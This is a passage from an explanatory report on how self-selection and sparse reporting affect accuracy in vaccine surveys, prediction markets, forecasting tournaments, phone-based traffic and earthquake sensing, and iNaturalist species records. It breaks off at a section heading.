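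The effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would be as accurate. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about the squared standard deviation divided by m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × correlation²)

For the 250,000 respondents this is about 39. The usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would be 0.2 points either side of 58%.

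A correlation of 0.005 is about 80 times the 0.00006 that random sampling would typically produce. In terms of response rates, getting 58% from an evenly split population requires answers from about 11.4 in every 10,000 "yes" people and about 8.2 in every 10,000 "no" people, so the "yes" side is nearly 40% more likely to take part. If 25 million people answered in the same proportions, the survey would still report 58%, but the stated margin of error would shrink to 0.02 points.

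Whether a random 5% survey is more accurate than records covering 80% of a population depends on the correlation between being in the records and what is being measured. In a population of a million, the survey has 50,000 respondents. The records are as accurate as a random sample of only about 1,600 if the correlation is 0.05, and of about 138,000 if it is 0.005. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, since everyone in it took part. It can be calculated only once the true value is known, for instance after an election. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

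### Three surveys of the same fact

Vaccination offered a rare chance to measure this error because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared three online surveys with those counts from January to May 2021. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, invited a random selection of Facebook users each day. The Census Bureau texted or emailed a random selection of households. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed a standing panel. Ipsos recruits the panel's members by post and gives tablets and internet access to those who have none at home.

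| Survey | Respondents | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | Main characteristics used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender |
| Census Bureau | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | Age, sex, education, race |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points | Age, gender, education, race, region, income and, in some waves, party |

The Axios–Ipsos margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the other two surveys' margins almost never did. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10.

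The CDC's count is also imperfect, because some states report doses late. Bradley and colleagues used figures that the CDC had already corrected for known delays, then recalculated the errors assuming the count was still off by 5% in either direction. The Facebook error would then be between 14 and 20 points and the Census error between 11 and 17.

The Axios–Ipsos survey was accurate because of how it recruited people, not because it was small. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. About half of the Ipsos panel members who received a questionnaire answered it. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) gives response rates of 6.6% to 7.8% for the Census survey, while only 0.5% to 1.5% of the Facebook users who saw an invitation on a given day answered. The Census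 and Facebook surveys both invited people at random, but so few accepted that the respondents had largely selected themselves.

### What reweighting could not fix

Pollsters usually correct for uneven participation by giving more weight to respondents from groups that answer less. The Facebook survey did this for age and gender but not for education or race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to have had a dose. Leaving out education therefore explains part of the error.

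Failing to weight for education and race can't explain most of the error, because the Census Bureau weighted for both and was still 14 points off. Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Suppose half of a group has had a vaccine dose, and 8% of the vaccinated members answer the survey but only 5% of the unvaccinated members do. About 62% of the group's answers then come from vaccinated people, and counting the group twice as heavily doesn't change that share.

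Andridge suggests that people who opposed vaccination were less inclined to fill in a questionnaire about the pandemic, perhaps especially one from the government. Politics and rural living may also have mattered. The Census Bureau can't ask about party preference, and neither large survey weighted for whether people lived in urban or rural areas.

To test how much the weights contributed, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March wave of Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender, the two main characteristics used to weight the Facebook survey. This raised the Axios–Ipsos error by 1 point, so its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey. Most of the Axios–Ipsos panel's advantage therefore came from who was in it rather than from the weights.

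Weights cannot remove this kind of bias, but an organiser may be able to detect it. Andridge's method predicts each respondent's vaccination status from demographics such as age and education, then compares the average prediction among respondents with the average for the whole population, calculated from census data. If the respondents' average is higher, they are probably more likely to be vaccinated. The model's estimate of the difference depends on r, the correlation between predicted and actual status, and on what drives people to respond. If only demographics affect who responds, non-respondents differ from respondents by r times the gap in predictions. If only vaccination status affects who responds, they differ by 1/r times the gap. When r is 0.5, the true difference therefore lies between half the gap and twice the gap. Andridge found that this method would have shown the direction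 of the error in both surveys and put useful bounds on its size, without needing the CDC's count.

### Can a biased survey still show trends?

The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani, replied to an early version of the Bradley paper in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but argue that it was never meant to estimate a national percentage. They built it to spot sudden changes, such as local outbreaks, which a steady bias need not hide.

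They also argue that an effective sample size applies only to the question it was calculated for. Someone deciding where to send vaccination teams, for example, needs to know which states are furthest behind. Ranking the states as accurately as the Facebook survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Axios–Ipsos had about 20 respondents per state, too few to rank them.

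Their third objection is that the surveys asked different questions. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer. Some unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could still answer yes on behalf of a relative. If so, part of the gap between the surveys came from false answers rather than from who took part. Bradley and colleagues reply that the Axios–Ipsos wording could also have led people to misreport, and that the overall effect is unclear. Neither team could compare the two wordings on the same people.

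Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model supports both sides of the argument about trends. For example, a population might have two equal halves, where people in the second half are half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer surveys. Four out of five respondents then come from the first half. When 40% of the first half and 20% of the second have had a dose, the true rate is 30% and the survey estimate is 36%. When those figures reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has doubled although nobody's willingness to respond has changed, so, as the designers say, a growing error doesn't prove that a survey is getting worse. But the survey also shows a rise of 36 points when the real rise was 30, which supports Bradley and colleagues' point that a biased survey can misjudge change as well as level.

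Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the survey estimated weekly changes in the percentage of people vaccinated in the US much better than the percentage itself. Its median effective sample size was about 10,000 for the weekly change but only 15 for the percentage. The typical weekly error was only 0.7 points, but errors of that size in the same direction add up to about 10 points over the fourteen weeks they studied. The survey was therefore much better for detecting a week of fast vaccination than for measuring progress over a season.

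The same Facebook survey did worse in India, where Yang and colleagues found a median error of 39 points from about 25,000 responses a week. A telephone survey of 2,700 people was off by 16 points. Three-quarters of the Facebook respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of adults. Yang and colleagues calculate a smaller correlation for India than for the US (0.004 against 0.008) and infer that selection was less biased there. That inference is doubtful, because the correlation also shrinks when a survey reaches a smaller share of the population. The response rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are a better basis for comparing selection between countries. If a third of Indian adults had had a dose and the survey reported 72%, vaccinated people must have been about five times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. In the US, an error of 16 points on a rate near 50%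 requires them to have been only twice as likely.

### A skewed crowd with accurate prices

Traders in a prediction market bet on what will happen, so they need not resemble the people whose behaviour they are predicting. In autumn 2024, critics argued that prediction markets favoured Trump because their traders were mostly young men. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, and Koleman Strumpf, an economist at Wake Forest University, tested this in October 2026 using Kalshi's trading records for the month before the 2024 election. Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in the findings, supplied the records with names removed.

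The traders were not representative of voters, as critics had said. Crane and Strumpf found that 86% of the traders were male, compared with about 47% of the voting public, and half were under 30, compared with about 20%. Their prices were nevertheless more accurate than poll-based forecasting models in most kinds of contest. The table gives average daily Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | Best poll-based model |
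|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national (1) | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| Presidency, by state and district (56) | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Senate seats (19) | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| House districts (24) | $0.2 million | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The first row depends on a single event. Kalshi gave Trump an average chance of about 57% and the models gave him about 50%, so Kalshi scored better because he won. If he had lost, Kalshi would have scored worse, at about 0.33 compared with about 0.25 for the models. The state results depend on much the same event, because the seven closest states all went the same way. The scores show that a skewed crowd can forecast well, but one election can't show that it usually forecasts better than the polls.

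Crane and Strumpf's explanation is more useful than the scores because it identifies when a skewed crowd will be wrong. In their model, the price error is roughly the product of two quantities, scaled by how strongly the chance of winning depends on the vote. The first is the selection gap, which is the difference between the traders and the electorate, with each trader weighted by the money they commit. The second is how much traders' beliefs depend on the group they belong to. The error is zero if either quantity is zero.

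Suppose the money in a market comes from people who live in areas 20 points less Republican than the country. If each of those points lowers a trader's estimate of the Republican vote by 0.05 points, the market will underestimate that vote by 1 point. In a close race, this might lower the price of a Republican win by 10 cents. If traders' estimates don't depend on where they live, the gap doesn't affect the price, however large it is. In a vaccine survey, the whole selection gap passes into the average, because respondents report a fact about themselves. When traders forecast purely from their own type and have equal stakes, the model's price error has the same form as Meng's survey error, a covariance divided by the average participation rate.

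The Kalshi records suggest that traders were politically unrepresentative but that their politics had little effect on their bets. Weighted by money, traders came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of the money went on Republican positions. Crane and Strumpf counted each trader as partly Republican and partly Democratic according to how their postcode area had voted. Among people who made a single trade, the Republican side put 7 percentage points more of its money on Republican positions than the Democratic side did. There was no difference among people who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the money. Active traders like these move prices most in other markets too.

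The finding that heavy traders' bets don't follow their politics is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four-fifths of their money came from people who bet on both sides of the presidential contest. Someone who buys and resells contracts all day may hold a position without any opinion about who will win. Among heavy traders who bet mostly on one side, a partisan gap of about 5 points remained. Kalshi's prices also moved closely with those on other exchanges, so traders elsewhere may have done some of the forecasting.

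The exceptions fit the explanation. The exchange PredictIt caps each person's stake at $850 per contract, which prevents a few active traders from outweighing everyone else. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, though this comparison covers only 239 people. In 2024 PredictIt scored 0.219 on the national race, between Kalshi and the polls. The House district markets had too little money to attract skilled traders. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election and beat the polling model FiveThirtyEight in only 4 of the 24 districts. Betting on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts there would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf concede that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week for Kalshi.

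### Who stays in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments also have a skewed crowd, and it becomes more skewed as people leave. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were all graduates, and the proportion of men was about the same as among Kalshi's traders. Many people who sign up hardly take part. This happened on Budescu and Chen's forecasting website, and that study's results for weighted crowds cover only the minority who answered enough questions.

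Researchers have written much more about forecasters who stay than about those who leave, but the Kalshi records cover both. About 70% of its election traders made ten trades or fewer, and only 5% made more than 100. People who traded once lost 56 cents for every dollar they staked, while the most active group gained 1.5 cents. This doesn't show that practice makes people better, because someone whose first bet fails may give up, while someone whose bets succeed has more money to continue with. About half of the difference came from which side people took, since people who traded once put most of their money on Kamala Harris.

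The accuracy of a tournament's long-serving forecasters is a poor guide to how well the public would do. They may have improved with experience, but they are also the people who had enough interest, spare time and early success to continue.

Comparisons between methods are safer, because the Good Judgment Project assigned people to most of them at random, which spread whatever made volunteers unusual evenly across the groups. But random assignment protects a comparison only until people start to leave, because the method itself may affect who leaves. Suppose two groups each start with 50 good forecasters, who average a Brier score of 0.15, and 50 poor ones, who average 0.25, so each group averages 0.20. If one group's confusing trading screen drives away 30 of its poor forecasters, its average improves to 0.18 without anyone forecasting better. That improvement of about 11% is as large as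 the gain that Tetlock and colleagues credited to teams or to training. Tournament organisers should therefore report how many people left each group and how accurate they had been.

The results of even a clean comparison apply only to the sort of person who volunteers. The project's training helped its graduate volunteers, but it might help people more if they have never heard of base rates, or less if they find the lesson dull and skip it. The evidence on group discussion applies more widely, since untrained members of the public also forecast better after talking in small groups.

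### When it helps to let people choose

Meng's formula measures how far a sample's average is from the population's average. That gap is the error in a survey of vaccination, but not in a forecast, because the population's average opinion may itself be wrong. If everyone in Plymouth had guessed the weight of Galton's ox, including people who had never stood near one, the average might well have been worse. The sixpenny entry fee probably discouraged some of those people from guessing. Self-selection therefore helps when people who know more are more likely to take part, provided that they don't also tend to err in the same direction.

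Self-selection can make a crowd much more accurate on a yes-or-no question. Suppose 10 people out of 100 know a subject well enough to be right 90% of the time, while the other 90 are guessing. If all 100 vote, the majority is right about 80% of the time, because the guessers' votes often outweigh the informed ones. If only the 10 vote, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Forecasting platforms that let people skip questions allow them to leave a question to those who know more, but dull questions may attract nobody.

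For self-selection to help, people also have to recognize what they don't know. Suppose 30 people out of 100 are sure that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 10 know that it is Harrisburg, and 60 have no idea. If everyone votes and the undecided split evenly between the two, 60% choose Philadelphia. If the undecided abstain, 75% do. The crowd is wrong either way, but it looks more certain when people can choose whether to vote.

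People who report what they have seen, such as birdwatchers, choose where to look as well as whether to report. Their knowledge may make each record more accurate while their choice of places distorts the total. An organiser can usefully check whether a person's reason for taking part would also change their answer. People with a cough are more likely to fill in a survey about coughs, so the survey will overestimate how common coughs are. Someone who answers a question about Brazilian elections because they follow Brazilian politics is usually worth including, unless they follow it mainly as a supporter of one side.

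## How often must phones report to measure traffic or earthquakes?

Phones can measure traffic speed or ground shaking without asking their owners for an opinion, so researchers can test directly how much accuracy falls when fewer phones report or each phone reports less often. On a busy motorway, data from about 1% of cars, sent every 0.4 miles, gave close to the best accuracy available. For earthquake alerts, phones have to monitor the ground constantly, but each phone has to send data only when it detects shaking.

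### A hundred cars on a motorway

*Evaluation of traffic data obtained via GPS-enabled mobile phones* (Herrera, Work and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment called Mobile Century. On 8 February 2008, 165 students from the University of California, Berkeley, took turns driving 100 cars round loops on a ten-mile stretch of motorway near San Francisco for eight hours. Each car carried a Nokia phone with GPS. The researchers aimed for these cars to make up 2% to 5% of the traffic. About 6,000 vehicles an hour used the road, so reaching 5% took 300 passes an hour, or one loop per car every 20 minutes. The researchers planned shorter loops for the afternoon, when congestion usually slows the traffic.

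Each phone recorded its position and speed every three seconds, but sent a reading only when the car crossed one of 45 "virtual trip lines", each a line across the road defined by a pair of GPS coordinates. The researchers chose this method mainly for privacy, because a full record of someone's movements can reveal where they live even without a name attached. Each reading identified the trip line but not the phone. One server checked which phone had sent the reading but could not open it, and another opened it but could not identify the phone.

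To check the results, the researchers measured the true travel times of 4,268 vehicles with video cameras that recorded number plates at both ends of a 6.5-mile section. At 17 points along the section, they calculated travel times from phone readings and from loop detectors, which are wire coils in the road surface that sense passing cars. The phone estimates almost always fell within one standard deviation of the average camera time, while the detector estimates usually did not, because the detectors tended to overestimate speed. Phones in a few cars per hundred thus gave better speed estimates than sensors that register nearly every car. Herrera and colleagues concluded that data from 2% to 3% of drivers are enough to measure traffic speed accurately.

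That conclusion is based on one day, one road and a group of student drivers. Near some of the exits the test cars used, the phones reported lower speeds than the detectors, possibly because the students were slowing down to leave the motorway. If so, the cars shared this error, so more test cars on the same loops would not have removed it.

### Fewer cars or fewer reports?

The Mobile Century data let researchers vary the penetration rate (the share of cars that send data) separately from the reporting rate (how often each car sends it). *Computing Travel Times from Filtered Traffic States* (Mazaré, Tossavainen and Work, 2014) varied both rates across 917 scenarios. Seventeen of these used no phone data. The rest used 10% to 100% of the 2,200 recorded trips, 9 to 99 trip lines, and up to 16 loop detectors.

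In every scenario, a traffic model filled the gaps between reports. The model treats traffic rather like a fluid, in which cars cannot vanish and speed falls as they bunch together. It uses the current speeds along the road to predict those 30 seconds later, including how a jam spreads backwards. The program runs 100 copies of the model with slightly different random disturbances. The more closely the copies agree about a stretch of road, the more certain the prediction there is. When a phone reports a speed, the program moves the prediction towards it, moving it further when the copies disagree more. This technique is called an ensemble Kalman filter.

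Suppose the copies predict an average of 60 mph on one stretch, with a variance of 100, and a phone there reports 40 mph with an error variance of 25. The report gets a weight of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, so the new estimate is 44 mph. If the copies had a variance of only 5, the report would get a weight of about 0.17 and the estimate would be 57 mph. The report also corrects the estimates for stretches where no phone reported. If the copies' predictions for the next stretch have a covariance of 50 with their predictions for this one, the estimate there falls by 50/125 of the 20 mph gap, or 8 mph. Uncertainty tends to grow when no reports arrive, so the next report counts for more. Pooling rules that discount older forecasts are meant to do something similar, but usually with a fixed rate of decay.

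With enough phone data, the estimated travel times were within 6% of the camera times on average, both in free-flowing traffic and in jams. Accuracy barely improved beyond 137.5 cars an hour (half of the available trips) and 2.54 trip lines per mile. At that level, a car crossed each line every 26 seconds, and the program received about 350 reports per mile per hour, 15% of the number in the fullest scenario. All the trips together made up 1.5% to 3% of the traffic in the middle of the section, so half of them was roughly 1%. That is less than the 2% to 3% that Herrera and colleagues recommended, probably because the traffic model filled in some of what the missing cars would have reported.

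Doubling the number of cars produces as many reports as doubling the number of trip lines, but the information differs. Reports from one car share its driver's habits. If the errors in ten of them have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, together they give about as much information on the general speed of traffic as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent reports. Extra cars make the sample more representative and shorten the wait between reports at each point, while extra trip lines help more with finding where a jam begins.

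Fixed detectors were most useful when phone data were sparse. With 27.5 reporting cars an hour and 0.79 trip lines per mile, the travel time error after a morning accident was 29%, and adding six detectors cut it to 8%. With more than 137.5 reporting cars an hour, the same six detectors usually made little difference. They made the estimates worse in the evening rush hour when few cars reported, though Mazaré and colleagues think this was because the phone-only estimates were unusually accurate. Every scenario used past detector data to set how many cars normally join and leave the road, so phones might do worse on a road that has never had detectors. *Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction Method for Urban Arterial Roads* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) still treats a low share of reporting vehicles and patchy detectors as obstacles on city streets, and combines the two kinds of data.

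The errors of under 6% describe how well the program reconstructed journeys after they had happened. It calculated an imaginary car's travel time using the speeds along its route, including those recorded after it set off. A driver about to leave has only the current speeds. When the researchers assumed those speeds would not change, the travel times from detector data after the accident were more than 20% out, however many detectors they included. Extra phone data made this kind of estimate worse. With few reports, the program missed much of the jam and estimated speeds that were too high, but these happened to match the actual speeds once the accident had cleared. More frequent reports give a better picture of current traffic, but predicting a journey time also requires a forecast of how speeds will change.

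### How fast the target changes

After a crash, how often cars reaching the queue send data depends on the amount of traffic as well as the percentage of cars that report. If 2% report, a motorway with 6,000 cars an hour produces a report every 30 seconds on average, while a road with 300 cars an hour produces one every ten minutes. To get a report every minute on the quieter road, 20% of its cars would have to send data.

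Slowly changing quantities need far fewer reports. Mazaré and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kwon, Petty and Varaiya, which found that about three test cars an hour, over four to six days, could estimate a motorway's total delay for a year to within 10%. The cars would have been useless for spotting a crash, but the researchers wanted only the yearly total.

Data for setting fixed traffic-light timings can also be collected slowly. Wang, Jerome and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data*, retimed lights in Birmingham, Michigan, using location data from a small share of cars. Too few of those cars passed a junction in any one cycle to show how a queue formed. The researchers therefore combined three weeks of weekday data, shifting each car's record by a whole number of cycles so that all the cars appeared to arrive during the same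 one.

Suppose a light has a 90-second cycle and the data cover five hours a day for 15 days, or 3,000 cycles. Even if a reporting car arrives once every ten cycles, combining them all into one cycle gives data from 300 cars. This works because the lights repeat exactly and midday traffic is much the same from day to day. The new timings cut delays by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. The city could repeat the process every few weeks, whereas American cities usually retime such lights every three to five years.

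Earthquake warnings need much faster reports than traffic measurements do. An earthquake sends out fast but fairly weak P waves, followed by slower S waves that do more damage, and a warning has to reach people before the S waves do. S waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so each second of delay extends the zone without warning about 3.5 km further out.

### Phones that report only when shaken

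Google detects earthquakes using the accelerometers in Android phones, the motion sensors that phones use to turn the picture when someone tilts the screen. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, explain that a phone takes part only while it is plugged in and lying still. The phone checks its own sensor for a sudden change like the arrival of a P or S wave, and if it detects one, it sends the shaking data and an approximate location to Google's servers.

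The servers then search for an earthquake whose location and time would explain which phones shook and when. If one fits well enough, they estimate its magnitude and the area it will shake. For magnitudes above 4.5, they send two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for weak shaking. "Take Action," for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

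Someone knocking a table can set off one phone, but nearby phones will not then trigger in the order that a seismic wave would produce. Errors that affect many phones at once are harder to reject. According to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, three of the 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. More phones in the same storm would only have strengthened the false signal. Mousavi told Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, that the team separates thunder from earthquakes by the pattern in which phones respond. Thunder travels at the speed of sound, about a tenth of the speed of an S wave.

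In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, across 98 countries. Of the people who answered a survey attached to the alerts, 85% had felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%. Only people who received an alert could answer, so the survey cannot show how many earthquakes the system missed.

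### The underestimate in Türkiye

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 04:17, and another followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, the kind that could have woken people, although ten million people were close enough to need one. The table compares these alerts with later results.

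| Earthquake | "Take Action" alerts | Weaker alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye 2023, magnitude 7.8 | 469 | about 500,000 |
| Türkiye 2023, second earthquake | 8,158 | nearly 4 million |
| Simulation of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake with the revised method | 10 million | 67 million |
| Venezuela 2026, magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5 | 1.4 million | 10 million |

A lack of phones does not explain the failure, because a much smaller network, the Earthquake Network app, detected the same earthquake. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that 53 of the app's phones were monitoring within 100 km of the epicentre. Twenty of them were enough for the app to detect the earthquake within about 12 seconds and warn of strong shaking within 141 km, which gave some users up to 58 seconds. That warning reached only 382 people, because the app had about 33,000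 users in the whole country. Antakya, just outside the 141 km radius, was devastated, but people there were warned only of moderate shaking, about a minute ahead.

The magnitude of a large earthquake is hard to estimate early because the fault is still breaking. The fault in Türkiye took about 80 seconds to finish, so an alert sent after 12 seconds relied on a prediction of most of the event. Google revised its method for estimating magnitude, and according to experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*, the new method gives 7.4 for the same earthquake after 24 seconds. This is a weak test, because that earthquake prompted the revision and the engineers already knew its magnitude.

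The earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026 were a better test, because they were new. The system sent 1.4 million "Take Action" alerts, so it recognised that the shaking would be strong. It is less clear how many people who needed that alert got it in time. In Harvard's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi describes the videos people posted as the most straightforward evidence that the warnings worked, but people whose phones warned them too late had less reason to post one.

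### A fast detection with weak warnings

The best-documented case is a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul, in April 2025. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, report that the system detected it 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. An earlier Google article, Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, put the first alert at 8.0 seconds and the number of alerts at over 11 million.

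Reporting more often could hardly have made the detection faster. Eighteen phones on the coast were about 23 km from the epicentre, and the earthquake began 10 km down, so the P wave had to travel about 25 km to reach them. At about 6 km a second, that takes just over four seconds. By the same arithmetic, the wave reached the nearest official seismic station less than half a second later. The phones' advantage was their number, because confidently detecting and locating an earthquake takes several readings. Within 30 km of the epicentre, 560 phones detected the shaking, and there were only two stations.

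For "Be Aware" alerts, Mousavi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90% and a precision of 99%. They calculated both by dividing the region into squares about 20 km across and counting the people in each. About 90% of the people who felt at least weak shaking lived in squares that the alert reached in time, so they could have received it if they had an Android phone that was switched on and online. Half of them would have had more than 56 seconds of warning. About 1% of the people in alerted squares did not need the alert.

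The stronger "Take Action" alerts failed almost completely. Of the roughly 8 million people who experienced moderate or stronger shaking, only 117,000, about 1%, were in places that got one, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. The system estimated the magnitude at no more than about 6.0, slightly too low, which made the area for strong alerts too small. Most of these people had already received a "Be Aware" alert, which is little help to someone asleep with a silenced phone, though this earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues say that the number of "Be Aware" alerts hides this gap. They also describe magnitude 6.2 as a "sweet spot" for warning systems, large enough to matter but not so large that the size is hard to estimate.

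Stogaitis reports that the typical error in the system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. An error of 0.50 means misjudging the energy released by a factor of about 5.6, and an error of 0.25 by a factor of about 2.4. Improvements like this come from better calculations on the same early seconds of data, so warnings become more accurate without the delay of waiting for better data.

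The system's own alerts can also reduce the number of phones contributing data. An aftershock struck two minutes after the Marmara earthquake, and the system estimated its magnitude at 4.1, while other agencies estimated 4.7 to 5.9. The system's estimate may have been lower partly because people had picked up their phones after the first alert, and a phone in someone's hand cannot take part. Lingering shaking from the main earthquake also blurred the signal.

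### Where there are no phones

Phones measure the ground only where people live. Galderic Lastras, a geologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that many of the largest earthquakes begin under the sea, so phones detect them only when the waves reach land. Japan puts seismometers on the seabed for this reason. Phones are also less effective in thinly populated areas, where too few of them shake to give a good estimate. Mousavi and colleagues expect phones to be slower there than a well-spread network of stations, and recommend combining the two, much as loop detectors helped on the motorway when few cars sent data.

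A low share of the population can be enough where many people live close together. The second part of *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019) reports simulations of an app called MyShake and concludes that it would give useful warnings around the world if 0.1% of people had it. Roughly that share had downloaded it in the Los Angeles region, but most other places had too few users to evaluate the app properly. The Earthquake Network's users made up about 0.04% of Türkiye's population in 2023.

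### Sharing by default

People have to install MyShake or the Earthquake Network, and many do so only after an earthquake has frightened them. In the hours after the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, the Earthquake Network grew from 33,000 to 225,000 users in Türkiye. The rush overloaded its servers, and the app failed to detect the second earthquake nine hours later.

Google's system avoids this problem because it is part of the software on most Android phones and is on by default (Dumé, 2025, *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*). Android runs on about 70% of the world's smartphones, including more than 70% of those in Türkiye, so the system has contributors in place before an earthquake happens. Default participation also removes most of the self-selection that biases surveys, since phones take part whether or not their owners are interested in earthquakes.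 The readings don't depend on the owners' opinions either. The system is still biased towards places where many people own Android phones.

Lastras calls this "unintentional" citizen science, since most contributors never decided to join. Google collects only an approximate location, and phones send shaking data only when something triggers them, so the system gathers far less about each person than a live traffic map would. Stogaitis says people can turn off the alerts in their phone's settings, but he describes this as a choice about receiving alerts, not about supplying data. People who don't know their phones take part are unlikely to look for a way to stop.

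Relying on a default also gives one company control over who is warned. Lastras notes that civil protection authorities have no say in when the alerts go out. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worries that governments might not build their own systems because Google already has one. The BBC reports that Google originally said its system had performed well in Türkiye, and that details of the failure took more than two years to come out.

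## How reliable are observations sent in by volunteers?

Phones can detect an earthquake without their owners doing anything, but in many projects people choose what to record and send it in themselves. Their reports can be mistaken, and even a large set of accurate reports can mislead if volunteers look in some places and ignore others. The best evidence on both problems comes from iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photos or sound recordings of wild plants and animals and other users help identify them. The species name on a confirmed record is nearly always right when the species is common, but the site's coverage of the natural world is much less reliable.

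### How a record becomes "Research Grade"

iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* explains the rule. A record needs a date, a location and a photo or sound of a wild organism. It becomes Research Grade when more than two-thirds of the people who identified it agree on the species. At least two people must identify it, and the person who posted it can be one of them. If two people agree and a third disagrees, the majority is exactly two-thirds, which isn't enough, so the record needs one more person on the majority's side.

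This rule removes more errors when the second person judges independently. Suppose each person is wrong 10% of the time and everyone who is wrong picks the same lookalike. Two independent people agree on the right species 81% of the time and on the wrong one 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of the agreed records are wrong. If the second person simply accepts the first answer half of the time, about 6% of the agreed records are wrong. Identifiers on the site can see earlier answers, so some copying is likely. According to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*, the formula that combines identifications slightly favours dissenters because they have often turned out to be right.

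### The platform's own tests

Since January 2024, iNaturalist has tested its records by asking experienced users to re-identify a random sample. *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* describes the first round. Users could check a species if they had been the first to suggest it on at least three records where other users later agreed. Of the 1,232 people invited, 887 took part, and each record received an average of about four checks. Later rounds also required experience in the same part of the world.

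| Round | Records sampled | Where checkers needed experience | Research Grade records found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

Records still waiting for confirmation were less accurate. In the February 2024 round, iNaturalist found that 79% of them were correct.

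The figure for December 2025 is lower because 8% of records were counted as "uncertain", compared with 3% in earlier rounds. Checkers judged only 1% incorrect, so the lower figure doesn't mean that more records were wrong. iNaturalist says that it contacted about 1,000 fewer checkers and that no qualified person reviewed these records in time. Some of the 8% may still reflect real doubt, because the scoring rules also count a record as uncertain when checkers disagree or when a checker can confirm only a broader group, such as the genus. About 98.5% of the records that checkers could settle were correct.

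Averages like these mostly describe common species, because people post so many mallards and monarch butterflies. iNaturalist reports that accuracy was only 81% for common European fungi in the March 2024 round (95% confidence interval 68% to 91%). For rarely recorded North American insects, the estimate from all five rounds combined is 76%, based on 74 records. iNaturalist acknowledges in *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) that its samples of most rare groups are too small for a confident estimate.

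A site's overall accuracy can be high even when many of its records of a rare species are wrong, because a few mistakes about a common species can outnumber the genuine records of the rare one. Suppose people post 10,000 photos of a common butterfly and 100 of a rare lookalike, and misidentify 1% of the common ones as the rare one. Overall accuracy is 99%, but half of the 200 records of the rare butterfly are wrong.

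### Who checked the checkers?

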